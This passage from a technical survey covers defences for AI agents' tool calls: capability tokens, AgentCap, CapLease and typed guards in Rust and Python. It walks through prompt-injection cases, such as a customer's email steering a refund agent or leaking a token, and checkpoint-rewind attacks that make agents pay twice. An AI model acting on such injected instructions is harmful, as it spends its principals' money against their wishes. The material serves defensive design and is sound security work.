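Macaroon caveats can only restrict what a token permits, but a Biscuit block may also contain statements of fact, such as "the holder may read file 2". To stop holders from granting themselves rights by adding such facts, the specification makes the verifier's rules ignore facts from any block after the first by default.

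A developer can lose this protection by writing custom code to read the blocks. ArdurAI's *adr 017 biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics* records such a mistake in software whose tokens list the tools an agent may use. The program read the blocks in order and replaced the earlier list of tools with each new one. A holder could therefore gain tools by appending a longer list, even though every signature was valid. The program should have kept only the tools that appeared in every list.

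### AgentCap

Macaroons and Biscuit suit web services in general. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, designed a token specifically for an agent's tool calls. When the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the agent's MCP tools requests a token from a policy engine. If the engine approves, it signs a token for that call, and a separate gateway checks the token before it forwards the call to the tool. The token has thirteen fields:

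| Fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| Token identifier, audit reference | which token this is, and which decision produced it |
| Agent, session | who may use it, and in which session |
| Action, resource, declared intent | what it permits, and for what stated purpose |
| Issue time, expiry, call budget | how long it lasts, and how many calls it allows |
| Trust score, prerequisites, forbidden combinations | the agent's standing at issue, and the other tokens it must or must not hold |

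Under a sample banking policy, payment tokens last 30 seconds and allow one call. The gateway checks the signature and compares the agent, action and resource named in the token with the actual request. It also looks up whether the token has calls left and whether it has been revoked.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. Write *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the budget, *e* for the expiry and *d* for the number of further delegations allowed, with a prime for the new token. The new token is valid only if

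*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

For example, a supervising agent that may pay five refunds by 18:00 and has *d* = 2 could let a worker pay three refunds by 17:00 with *d* = 1. The worker could delegate once more, with *d* = 0, and the chain would end there. The gateway checks every link back to the policy engine's signature, so revoking one link disables everything below it. However, the rule compares each new token only with its parent, so it does not by itself stop the supervisor from letting several workers pay five refunds each.

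The same wrapper requests a token for both injected and legitimate calls, so the policy engine has to tell them apart. It does this mainly by recording where sensitive arguments came from. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, but allows it if the recipient also appears in the user's own request.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of simulated injection attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

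| Benchmark | Model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

When there was no attack, the agents' task completion rates were 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap than without it. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to produce a misleading written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The others used arguments that the policy did not protect or untrusted fields that it failed to label.

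These results depend on good policies, which the experimenters wrote by hand from each benchmark's tools and user tasks. They fixed the policies before the tests, but did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Hand-written policies may also explain part of AgentCap's advantage over Progent, whose policies GPT-4o wrote. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the two stopped attacks about equally well, but under attack the agent completed 74.88% of its tasks with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent.

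AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal, which could let an attacker disable the agent. By default the score starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after a refusal and recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after a normal result. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments. With these numbers, one refused call would block payments until the agent had produced 79 normal results.

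### Steering a component that holds a token

Injected text cannot create a valid token. A single guess at a 128-bit signature succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But a call-level attacker does not need to forge a token if the model can use a tool that already holds one.

Suppose the shop adds a tool called `import_settings`, which loads holiday opening hours from a file. The developer gives it a `LimitSetter` because some settings files also contain the refund limit. Ana attaches a file with a limit of 5,000 and asks the assistant to import it. The model has no token for the limit, but the tool uses its own to change it, which is the same failure that occurred with Tymshare's compiler.

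In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and of the agent toolkit from Stripe, a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

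Mellafe Zuvic's own guard, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on a list that the operator had written. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison with NaN is false, so a check for amounts above the limit never refuses it. The refund agent's `refund` function has the same flaw.

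Hardy's remedy is to have the caller supply the permission. If `import_settings` must get its `LimitSetter` from its caller, the model cannot use it to change the limit. This is harder to apply to the model itself, because the owner's instructions and Ana's email are in the same context. Like the compiler, the model serves two parties, and it has no reliable way to separate their authority.

A developer can still limit the damage by narrowing what the model's tokens permit. For each complaint, the shop could give the agent a token that permits a refund only to the customer who placed the order, and only up to the order's price. Ana could still trick the agent into refunding an order that arrived intact, but not into paying her 4,800 dollars for a cheap one.

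A token is no better than a guard against a value-level attacker, since the owner may still approve a forged address.

### Stolen tokens

Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Unlike an object reference, a signed token can leave its process as text in an email. If a token is in the model's context, an attacker can inject an instruction to include it in a reply.

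*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping keys and credentials in a wallet, a separate process that the model can use only through a fixed interface. The wallet never returns a private key. It also gives the same message for every refusal, so an attacker cannot learn its rules by testing them.

Their design makes a copied token useless by binding it to its holder:

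1. The issuer includes the holder's identity, which is linked to a public key, in the token.
2. When the holder presents the token, the service replies with a random string.
3. The holder signs the string with the matching private key.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key, and only then acts on the request.

The service uses a new string each time, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded answer. A macaroon can impose a similar condition with a caveat that requires a message signed with a particular private key. A caveat can instead restrict the token to one network address, which is simpler but does not stop a thief on the same network.

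Binding a token to its holder does not solve the confused deputy problem, because an agent steered by untrusted input is still the rightful holder. If the model sends the wallet a request to use a token, the wallet can produce a valid proof whether the request began with the owner or with Ana.

### Revocation

The owner may also need to cancel a token, for instance when the assistant leaves the shop. This is easy within one program. Semgrep describes giving a component a forwarding object instead of the real one. The forwarding object passes requests to the real object until the developer's code switches forwarding off, which takes effect immediately.

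Cancelling a signed token is harder, because its signature remains valid. A service that checks tokens offline, using only the token and a key, cannot detect that the owner has cancelled one. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore prefer to have services query an online checker about each token. This slows every request, and a service that cannot reach the checker must either refuse valid tokens or risk accepting cancelled ones.

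If tokens last five minutes and services check them offline, a thief can use a stolen token for at most five minutes, but honest holders need a new one just as often. Another option is to send services a list of cancelled tokens. RFC 9770, an IETF standard published in June 2025, describes how to do this, using hashes to identify the tokens without exposing them. Biscuit gives every block its own revocation identifier, so an issuer can cancel a token together with everything that holders have derived from it.

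Revocation is delayed even in *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025), which is built to work without a network. A revocation is a signed statement that a service can check offline, but it has no effect on a service until the service receives it.

The conflict hardly arises for the refund limit, because the service that stores the limit also checks the tokens. It can keep a separate root key for each token in its database. Deleting that key immediately cancels the token and every weaker token derived from it. Until then, a holder can use the token repeatedly unless the service also counts its uses.

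## Replay of tokens and approvals

A signature shows that a token is genuine, but not whether someone has already used it. Replay means using a permission more times than the owner allowed. Replaying a refund token refunds the customer again. Using a token that sets the refund limit to 200 twice in a row has the same effect as using it once, but if the owner lowers the limit to 100 between the two uses, the second use raises it back to 200.

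### Reusing an old token

A service can restrict reuse in several ways, which differ in how much it has to store:

| Remedy | What the service stores | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time in the token | nothing, but it needs a reliable clock | any number of uses before the token expires |
| Nonce, a random string that the service issues for one request | each nonce until someone uses it or it expires | reuse, if the service accepts a nonce more than once |
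| List of used identifiers | each identifier until its token expires | reuse at a server that does not have the list |

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines a web standard in which the client signs a short proof and sends it with its token. A thief who copies the proof can try to use it until it expires. An OpenID working-group discussion, *DPoP & resource leaks*, points out that a nonce alone does not prevent this. The service must also record each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept that proof. Drafts of the standard had played down this record-keeping because of the burden on large services.

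All servers that check tokens need to share the list. The documentation of AttestoPhoenix, a library that implements DPoP, warns that if each server keeps its own list in memory, an attacker can replay a captured proof once on each server. The list must also survive a restart.

SUDP, a protocol that Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed for agents, combines these remedies. A trusted component called the custodian holds the user's secret, such as an API key, and the agent never receives it. A request goes through four steps:

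1. The agent proposes one exact operation *o*, including its expiry time and the number of times it may run.
2. The custodian generates a random string *r* and stores it.
3. The user's device displays *o*. If the user approves, the device signs H(*r*, H(*o*)), where H is a hash function, and sends the custodian this signature together with a key that unlocks the stored secret.
4. The custodian deletes *r*, checks the signature against *o*, and carries out the operation itself.

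The custodian deletes *r* even if a later check fails, so nobody can submit the same approval twice.

### A new token for an old approval

An agent can also repeat an action by asking for a new token. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. Suppose the owner of the shop approves one refund of 80 dollars to Ana:

1. The issuer finds the approval and creates a single-use token, *z*₁.
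2. The agent presents *z*₁. The payment service pays Ana 80 dollars and marks *z*₁ as used.
3. The network loses the reply, so the agent sees only a timeout.
4. The agent requests the refund again. The issuer finds the same approval and creates *z*₂.
5. The payment service has no record of *z*₂, so it pays Ana another 80 dollars.

Each token worked only once, but the shop paid two refunds when the owner had approved only one. This can happen without an attacker, but Ana could also cause it by emailing to say that her money never arrived.

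Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, demonstrated a more deliberate version. A payee who controls a receipt-confirmation service makes it return a malformed reply that crashes the agent just after a payment. The agent's framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. It generates a new reference number for the second payment, so the bank's check for duplicates finds no match. The attack produced duplicate payments in all ten trials with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, and in none of ten runs without a checkpoint.

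Rewinding an agent can also restore a used approval. In a second attack, an employee gets a manager's approval token to delete one customer's data, uses it, and rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The employee then uses the same token to delete another customer's data. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted both attempts, but a server that recorded used tokens rejected them.

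Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request when they cannot tell whether it worked. They ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart.

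The best current models can do much better on lost acknowledgements. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents in LIMBO, a simulated set of services. Six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs after a lost acknowledgement. They had been told to do everything exactly once, and they usually checked whether the first attempt had worked before trying again. But the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Li counted actual duplicates, whereas Xu and colleagues counted repeated requests.

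### Counting uses of the approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of a token. It relies on another component to decide whether an action is allowed in the first place. For each allowed action, a database called the ledger stores:

- the action, consisting of the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects
- the confirmation event, which identifies the particular occasion on which the owner approved the action
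- the budget *b*, which is the number of times the action may happen

The ledger allows only one record for each pair of action and confirmation event, so a repeated request returns the existing record. If Ana later deserves another 80-dollar refund, the owner approves it separately, which creates a new confirmation event and a new record.

A record contains *b* slots, one for each permitted use. Each slot moves through three states:

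1. **Issued.** The ledger creates the slot, and the agent receives a signed description of the record, called a manifest.
2. **Prepared.** Just before the call, the executor, which is the program that makes the call, checks the manifest, the agent's identity and the expiry time. The ledger then changes the slot from issued to prepared in a single atomic step, so if two workers try to use the slot together, only one succeeds. It also computes a key for the call, *k* = H(record identifier, slot number, tool).
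3. **Committed.** The payment service returns a receipt containing *k*, and the ledger marks the slot as committed.

Suppose the network again loses the reply after Ana's payment. When the agent repeats its request, the ledger finds the original record with its only slot already prepared, and the executor sends the payment again with the same *k*. The payment service has already processed that key, so it returns the old receipt without paying again. If instead the first request had never reached the payment service, the retry would make the payment. The same retry works in both cases, so the ledger does not need to record which one occurred.

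The owner can revoke a slot until it becomes prepared. An agent that delegates a task must give up part of its own budget. This stops a supervisor with one refund left from letting several workers each pay that refund, which AgentCap's delegation rule alone does not prevent.

For any one approval, let *N*issue be the number of slots the ledger makes available, *N*admit the number that become prepared, and *N*effect the number of times the action actually happens. CapLease guarantees that

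*N*effect ≤ *N*admit ≤ *N*issue ≤ *b*.

The first inequality requires the payment service to perform at most one payment for each key. The second holds because each slot can become prepared only once. The third holds because the ledger never creates a second record for the same action and confirmation.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody can roll the ledger back to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault in HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored a snapshot. Confirmation identifiers must also be stable. If a slow approval page generates a new identifier each time the owner presses the button, a second press turns one decision into two approvals.

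### Why the receiving service needs the key

A service provides idempotency if it performs an operation at most once per key and returns the original result for repeats. Li proves that without idempotency, an agent cannot always avoid duplicates by checking whether the first request went through. A refund request that timed out may be lost or still waiting in a queue, and every check gives the same answer in both cases until the queued request takes effect. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry one that is delayed long enough, and pay the refund twice.

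Waiting longer before the check helps only if the delay has a known limit. In LIMBO, when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every write, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first request without a key.

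Software should choose the key, because a model may change it between attempts. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an unnecessary second one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. CapLease computes *k* from the record, so the model doesn't choose it.

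Many services don't accept idempotency keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common format for sending one over the web, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

Even when duplicates are prevented, the owner may still not know whether the payment happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), by a different Xu, tested this by crashing an agent's runtime after an action had taken effect but before the runtime recorded it. A version with keys and a ledger, but no step to check the outcome with the target service, produced no duplicates but left all 100 cases unresolved. The full system resolved them but processed only about one-seventh as many actions per second as a version without protection. Part of that slowdown came from other features, such as tamper-evident logs.

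### Recognising the same action

The ledger has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. CapLease does this with rules specific to each tool, and rejects any request that the rules cannot classify. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the rules reduced the share of missed pairs from 13.9% to 0.9%. They did not treat any of 324 pairs of calls with different effects as equivalent.

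Identical requests can be separate actions, which is why the confirmation event matters. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes. They estimate that about a quarter of the recoveries caused harm, usually by repeating a change already made. A rule that blocked any repeated call with the same arguments would have stopped every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries they examined. But it would also have blocked necessary writes in 30 episodes, for example when an agent emptied a shopping cart and had to add the same product again.

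Some systems use time instead of a confirmation event. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an outside service sent a request to an agent, then sent it again eight seconds later after a proxy wrongly reported that the first had failed. The developers fixed this by storing a hash of each request for 30 seconds and returning the earlier response to any match. This would still let through a retry after 31 seconds, and it would block a genuine second request that was identical to the first and arrived ten seconds later. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), the key includes a time period, so a retry that crosses into the next period gets a different key.

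Limiting repeats cannot prevent an agent from doing the wrong thing once. In a third of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov confirmed, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

### How CapLease performed

Xu and colleagues compared CapLease with four earlier systems on 282 workflows. Progent and SUDP appeared above. PACT tracks where each argument of a call came from, and AIRGuard checks the agent's authority just before it acts. The table gives the share of workflows in which each kind of failure occurred:

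| System | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for an old approval | Same token or call used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Use counting alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether an action is allowed, and they score 100% because they do not count how often an approval has been used. Counting alone, however, does not show whether the first action was legitimate.

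SUDP's result depends on the test letting a repeated request obtain a new grant under the original confirmation. In SUDP's own design, the user's device must sign each grant, so a person would see a second request and could refuse it. The failure is more likely where software signs on the user's behalf.

The experimenters also ran 12,000 trials in which they killed and restarted CapLease's processes at various points. CapLease produced no duplicates when the receiving service honoured the key, but it did when the service ignored the key. The three ledger steps together took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

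These results assume that developers have described their tools correctly. Across 9,584 security cases, correct descriptions led to no unsafe actions. Labelling a state-changing tool as read-only made 97.1% of the cases unsafe, and treating outside content as if it came from the user made 94.1% unsafe. Leaving out the organisation's policy affected only 1.5%. The first two errors cause the authority check to reach the wrong result, and CapLease then correctly counts uses of an approval that should not have been granted.

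Agents safely completed more tasks when refusals included more explanation. On 100 tasks under attack, they completed 9% without structured feedback, 37% with it, and 55% when they used the stated reason to make a new plan. But a detailed refusal can reveal a private setting to an attacker, as in Dongol's Permission Probe, so a developer has to consider who can read it.

### An ordinary server ledger

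Xu and colleagues built a second version, a server ledger, that gives the agent no manifest. It uses the same records, states and keys, but the agent receives only a reference to its record and asks the server to perform each step. The server ledger prevented every replay that CapLease prevented.

The two perform equally well because both keep the count in the database. A token cannot reliably carry its own count, because anyone who kept an earlier copy also has the earlier count. The manifest is still useful when separate components propose and carry out actions, since the component that carries out an action can read what the approval covers. An organization that keeps its approvals and settings in one service gains little from the manifest.

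### Guards and linear types

The refund guard prevents reuse by clearing `confirmed`, but that variable exists only in memory. If a framework restores a checkpoint of the guard's memory saved before the approval was used, the approval comes back. If the program crashes after clearing `confirmed` but before making the change, the owner has to approve the change again. A guard therefore needs the same kind of durable record as a token issuer, stored where rewinding the agent cannot affect it.

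Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose a guard that logs every irreversible call and, after a restore, uses a language model to check whether a new call repeats an old one. They have not built the guard, which would make a language model part of the trusted base.

A type system can express a one-time permission as a linear type, whose values a program must use exactly once. If `approval` has such a type, a compiler rejects this program before it runs:

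```text
let first  = refund approval "ana@example.com" 80 in
let second = refund approval "ana@example.com" 80 in   -- error: approval already used
(first, second)
```

Fonseca's *AeonBox* applies this idea to an agent that writes small programs to work with GitHub. Each program receives a linear value representing the current session. Reading a private repository uses up that value and returns a new one that records the read. The program cannot reuse the old value, which would still have allowed it to post publicly.

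However, the compiler checks each program separately. If Ana's refund times out, the agent may write a second program that also uses `approval` once. Both programs are correct, but if the runtime gives each a fresh approval, Ana receives two refunds. AeonBox addresses the same problem for sessions by tracking them across programs at run time.

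## Static types in the developer's own code

The refund guard works only if every function that changes the limit calls it. Suppose a developer later adds a function that restores settings from a backup and forgets to call the guard. The program runs normally, and a test reveals the mistake only if it covers that function. A type checker can find the mistake without running the program. It works out the type of every expression in the source code and reports an error wherever a function receives an argument of the wrong type. For this to work, the developer has to choose types that make an unguarded write a type error.

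### Proposed and admitted changes

The article *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* applies static types to an agent that writes to its own long-term memory. It uses one type for a write the agent has proposed and another for a write that trusted code has admitted. The function that saves a write accepts only the admitted type. Rust programmers call this the typestate pattern.

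The admitted type must be opaque, which means that only its own module can construct its values. Rust enforces this through private fields, because code outside a module cannot build a record that has a field it cannot access. A module for the refund limit could look like this:

```rust
mod settings {
    use std::sync::Mutex;                         // one thread at a time

    static LIMIT: Mutex<u32> = Mutex::new(100);   // private to this module

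    pub struct Proposed { pub limit: u32 }        // any code can construct one
    pub struct Admitted { limit: u32 }            // only this module can

    pub fn admit(change: Proposed) -> Option<Admitted> {
        if owner_confirmed(change.limit) {        // the check at run time
            Some(Admitted { limit: change.limit })
        } else {
            None
        }
    }

    pub fn write(change: Admitted) {
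        *LIMIT.lock().unwrap() = change.limit;
    }
}
```

The listing leaves out `owner_confirmed`, which makes the same comparison as the refund guard and then clears the confirmation.

When Ana's email makes the model ask for a limit of 5,000, the agent's tool constructs a `Proposed` value and passes it to `admit`. The owner has confirmed nothing, so `admit` returns `None`, and the tool has nothing that it can pass to `write`. A developer who tries to skip `admit` gets an error from the compiler:

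```rust
settings::write(settings::Proposed { limit: 5000 });
// error: expected `Admitted`, found `Proposed`

settings::write(settings::Admitted { limit: 5000 });
// error: field `limit` of struct `Admitted` is private
```

The article adds a third type for evidence. A model's output might attribute a new refund policy to an internal document, but the component that fetched the document can identify the source more reliably. That component attaches the real source to the proposal and returns a "witnessed" write, the only type the admitting function accepts. This prevents the model from inventing a source, although it can still copy a false value from a real one.

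### What the compiler guarantees

A type system is sound if, in every run of every program it accepts, each expression produces only values of the type that the checker gave it. In a sound language, the argument for the refund limit has four steps:

1. Only `write` changes `LIMIT`.
2. `write` accepts only values of type `Admitted`.
3. Only code in the `settings` module can construct an `Admitted`.
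4. Within that module, only `admit` does so, and only after `owner_confirmed` returns true.

Every change to the limit therefore requires a successful call to `admit`. The compiler enforces steps 2 and 3 across the whole program, including error handlers and other code that no test reaches. A reviewer can check steps 1 and 4 by reading one short module. Mettler and colleagues use similar reasoning for money in an online game. Creating money requires a `Currency` object, so a reviewer who reads two small classes can confirm that trades between players never create money.

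The argument fails if the language lets code ignore the language's rules. Ordinary Java has native methods, which run code from another language and can change any object. Rust has blocks marked `unsafe`, in which a developer can turn the number 5,000 directly into an `Admitted` value. A Rust developer can tell the compiler to forbid such blocks in the program's own code.

The compiler proves only that no code skips `admit`. Whether a change should be admitted depends on what the owner has confirmed, which the compiler cannot determine in advance, so `admit` is still a runtime guard. If a bug makes `owner_confirmed` always return true, the program still compiles and Ana gets her limit. Like any guard, `admit` also does not stop a value-level attacker.

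An `Admitted` value also doesn't expire. If the program keeps one for a week, `write` will accept it even if the owner has since changed their mind. Rust does prevent the program from using the same value twice, unless the developer makes the type copyable.

Static types protect well against a call-level attacker, who cannot change the program itself. They don't protect code that the compiler never checked, or a limit stored in a file that another tool can overwrite.

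### The same design in Python

Python has type hints, which separate programs such as mypy and Pyright check, though Python itself ignores them at run time. The quickest way to give admitted limits their own type is `NewType`:

```python
from typing import NewType

Admitted = NewType("Admitted", int)

def admit(limit: int) -> Admitted | None:
    return Admitted(limit) if owner_confirmed(limit) else None

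def write(change: Admitted) -> None:
    settings.limit = change

write(5000)              # rejected: an int is not an Admitted
write(Admitted(5000))    # accepted
```

The checker also rejects `write(Admitted(100) + 4900)`, because adding to an `Admitted` gives an ordinary integer. It rejects `write(admit(5000))` because `admit` may return `None`, so the developer has to handle a refusal. If the developer declares the `limit` attribute as an `Admitted`, the checker will reject the direct assignment `settings.limit = 5000`.

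However, the last line of the listing shows that `Admitted` is not opaque. Any code can call it, and the call returns its argument unchanged, according to the Python documentation's *typing* page. `NewType` therefore guards against a developer forgetting about `admit`, but not against one writing `Admitted(...)` to silence an error message. *PEP 675* (Srinivasan and Bleaney, 2021) cites CVE-2020-13596, a vulnerability in the web framework Django, as a failure of this approach. Django lets developers mark text as safe to display, and nothing checks that it is.

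### Final and LiteralString

Declaring a name as `Final` makes the checker reject any later assignment to it. This suits a value that nobody should change while the program runs, such as an absolute maximum for refunds:

```python
MAX_LIMIT: Final = 1000
MAX_LIMIT = 5000         # rejected
```

`Final` prevents a name from being reassigned but doesn't protect the contents of the object it refers to. If the developer declares the payee set as `Final`, the checker still accepts `payees.add("mallory@example.com")`. A `frozenset` would prevent this because it has no method for adding members. For settings stored in a dictionary, Python 3.13 added `ReadOnly`, which makes the checker reject assignments to particular keys.

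`LiteralString` restricts where text can come from. Srinivasan and Bleaney designed it to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in data. If a program builds a query by inserting a user's ID into SQL text, an ID of `user123; DROP TABLE data;` can delete the table. The safe method is to write a fixed query with a placeholder and pass the ID separately. In a sample of open-source projects that use the sqlite3 database library, about a third of queries came from a variable that could have contained user data.

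A parameter of type `LiteralString` accepts only text that the developer wrote in the source code. Joining two such strings gives another `LiteralString`, but joining one to an ordinary string gives an ordinary string, which the checker rejects. The developer of an agent could use this to protect its instructions:

```python
def set_instructions(text: LiteralString) -> None: ...

set_instructions("Answer refund requests politely.")    # accepted
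set_instructions("Answer politely. " + email.body)      # rejected
```

Declaring the agent's instructions as `LiteralString` stops a developer from accidentally making an email part of them. But the type checker also rejects instructions that the owner enters while the program is running, because they are not in the source code either. `LiteralString` cannot protect the refund limit, since it does not apply to numbers.

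`LiteralString` also falls short of noninterference. The checker examines what a string consists of, but not what determined the choice of string, so a function can return one of two literals depending on the contents of an email. Srinivasan and Bleaney show that a function can even convert any text into a `LiteralString` by looking up each letter in a table of one-letter literals and joining the results. Nobody is likely to write such a function by accident, and Srinivasan and Bleaney intend the type to catch honest mistakes, not to stop a developer who wants to get around it.

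Existing libraries may be slow to adopt the type. In its announcement *Accepting PEP 675*, the Python Steering Council expected that it would be hard to restrict widely used functions that already accept any string.

### Gaps that the checker leaves

Python's checkers are not sound, largely because of a type called `Any`. A checker lets code use an `Any` value wherever it expects some other type, without comparing the two. Each of these lines raises the limit without an error from the checker:

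```python
data = json.loads(attachment)      # the result has type Any
write(data["limit"])               # Ana chose this number

write(cast(Admitted, 5000))        # cast overrides the checker
write(5000)                        # type: ignore
setattr(settings, "limit", 5000)   # setattr accepts any value
```

The JSON example is the most worrying, because it doesn't require a developer to override anything. If the `import_settings` tool read its files this way, the limit in Ana's attachment would reach `write` without passing through `admit`. A reviewer can search the code for `cast` and `type: ignore`, but the word `Any` doesn't appear in these two lines. The developer can avoid the problem by first storing the number in a variable declared as an `int`, as in `limit: int = data["limit"]`. The checker then rejects `write(limit)`, because an `int` is not an `Admitted`, but the checker reports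 no error if the developer forgets this step.

The original refund agent called `setattr` in `change_setting`. The model supplies the attribute's name as a string at run time, so the type checker cannot compare the new value with the attribute's declared type.

`Any` also enters through functions without annotations, since a checker gives their parameters that type by default. A developer can switch off checking for a whole function with the decorator `@no_type_check`, which the Python typing specification describes in *Type checker directives*. Some libraries can also introduce errors because they describe their types in a separate stub file, which the checker uses without comparing it with the library's code.

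A developer can also create a second way to obtain an `Admitted` value. Python allows custom functions that test whether a value belongs to a type, and the type checker accepts their results. A function that reports any number below 1,000 as an `Admitted` would bypass `admit` for all those numbers. In Rust, adding `pub` to the private field lets any module construct the type. A less obvious mistake is to add `#[derive(Deserialize)]`, a common annotation that generates code for reading a type from JSON. Any module could then construct an `Admitted` from Ana's attachment.

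Run-time checks can restore soundness to partly typed code. *Gradual Typing in an Open World* (Vitousek and Siek, 2016) compares two ways to insert them. The first relies on callers to check what they pass, so it fails when the caller is ordinary Python without the inserted checks. The second puts the checks inside the typed functions, which test their arguments on entry and also test values they read from objects or receive from calls. A machine-checked proof shows that, in a model of Python, the second method stays sound whatever untyped code surrounds it. Such checks can at least halve a program's speed, according to *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (Nsofor and Greenman, 2025), and most gradually typed languages omit them.

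A developer can reasonably add one such check to `write`, the function that matters. If `Admitted` is a real class instead of a `NewType`, `write` can begin by checking `isinstance(change, Admitted)` and refuse anything that fails. That would catch Ana's number, which is a plain integer, but not code that constructs an `Admitted` itself.

### How common the gaps are

Nsofor and Greenman counted 28,478 uses of `Any` in 221 Python projects that run mypy. In 6,831 function signatures, `Any` was the type of a dictionary's values, which is a natural way to describe parsed JSON. They also found 652 comments that suppress mypy's error about a conflict between a method and the one it overrides. The study is still in progress, and many uses of `Any` are harmless.

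Most libraries leave much of their code without type hints. *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?* (Asare and Nadi, 2026) examined 11,021 libraries. About 83% had at least one fully annotated function, but in that group the median share of annotated functions was only 20%. Median coverage was lower for public functions (14%), the ones an agent's developer would call, than for private ones (37%). When developers did write hints, they seldom used `Any`.

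These figures depend heavily on what the researchers count. Asare and Nadi report 92% coverage for the web framework Flask, while Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon (2026), in *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks*, report 22%. The lower figure covers the whole repository and includes variables, which developers rarely annotate. Pyright could infer a type for 93% of the items without a hint, so a missing hint does not always leave the type unknown. OpenAI's Python library had the highest coverage of the 152 that Magalhães and colleagues studied, at 61%.

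None of these studies measured how often untrusted data reaches a protected setting through a gap. They suggest that if a developer adds types only to the refund module, the checker will examine the code that calls it loosely. Developers may also ignore the errors they get. Asare and Nadi cite a 2020 study in which only 15% of repositories with type hints passed mypy's checks, so a developer could easily miss a new error about the refund limit among the old ones.

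The choice of checker matters too. Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison* reports results from March 2026 on 139 test files that accompany Python's typing rules. Pyright handled 136 without a mistake, and mypy handled 81. Some of mypy's mistakes were false alarms, but in others it accepted code that the rules forbid. Pyrefly, which is itself a type checker, came third with 122.

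## Why Python cannot keep a field private

A type checker examines source code before the program starts. Once the refund agent is running, its limit is an attribute of an ordinary object, and only the Python interpreter could stop other code from changing it. According to the Python documentation's *Classes* page, nothing in Python can enforce data hiding, which depends entirely on convention. Only an extension written in C can hide its data from Python code.

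### Leading underscores

A single underscore at the start of a name, as in `_limit`, tells other programmers that the attribute is an internal detail. The interpreter treats it like any other attribute. Two underscores trigger name mangling, in which Python adds the name of the class to the name of the attribute:

```python
class Settings:
    def __init__(self):
        self._limit = 100        # private by convention only
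        self.__maximum = 1000    # Python stores this as _Settings__maximum

settings = Settings()
settings._limit = 5000               # works
settings.__maximum = 9000            # creates a new, unrelated attribute
settings._Settings__maximum = 9000   # changes the real maximum
```

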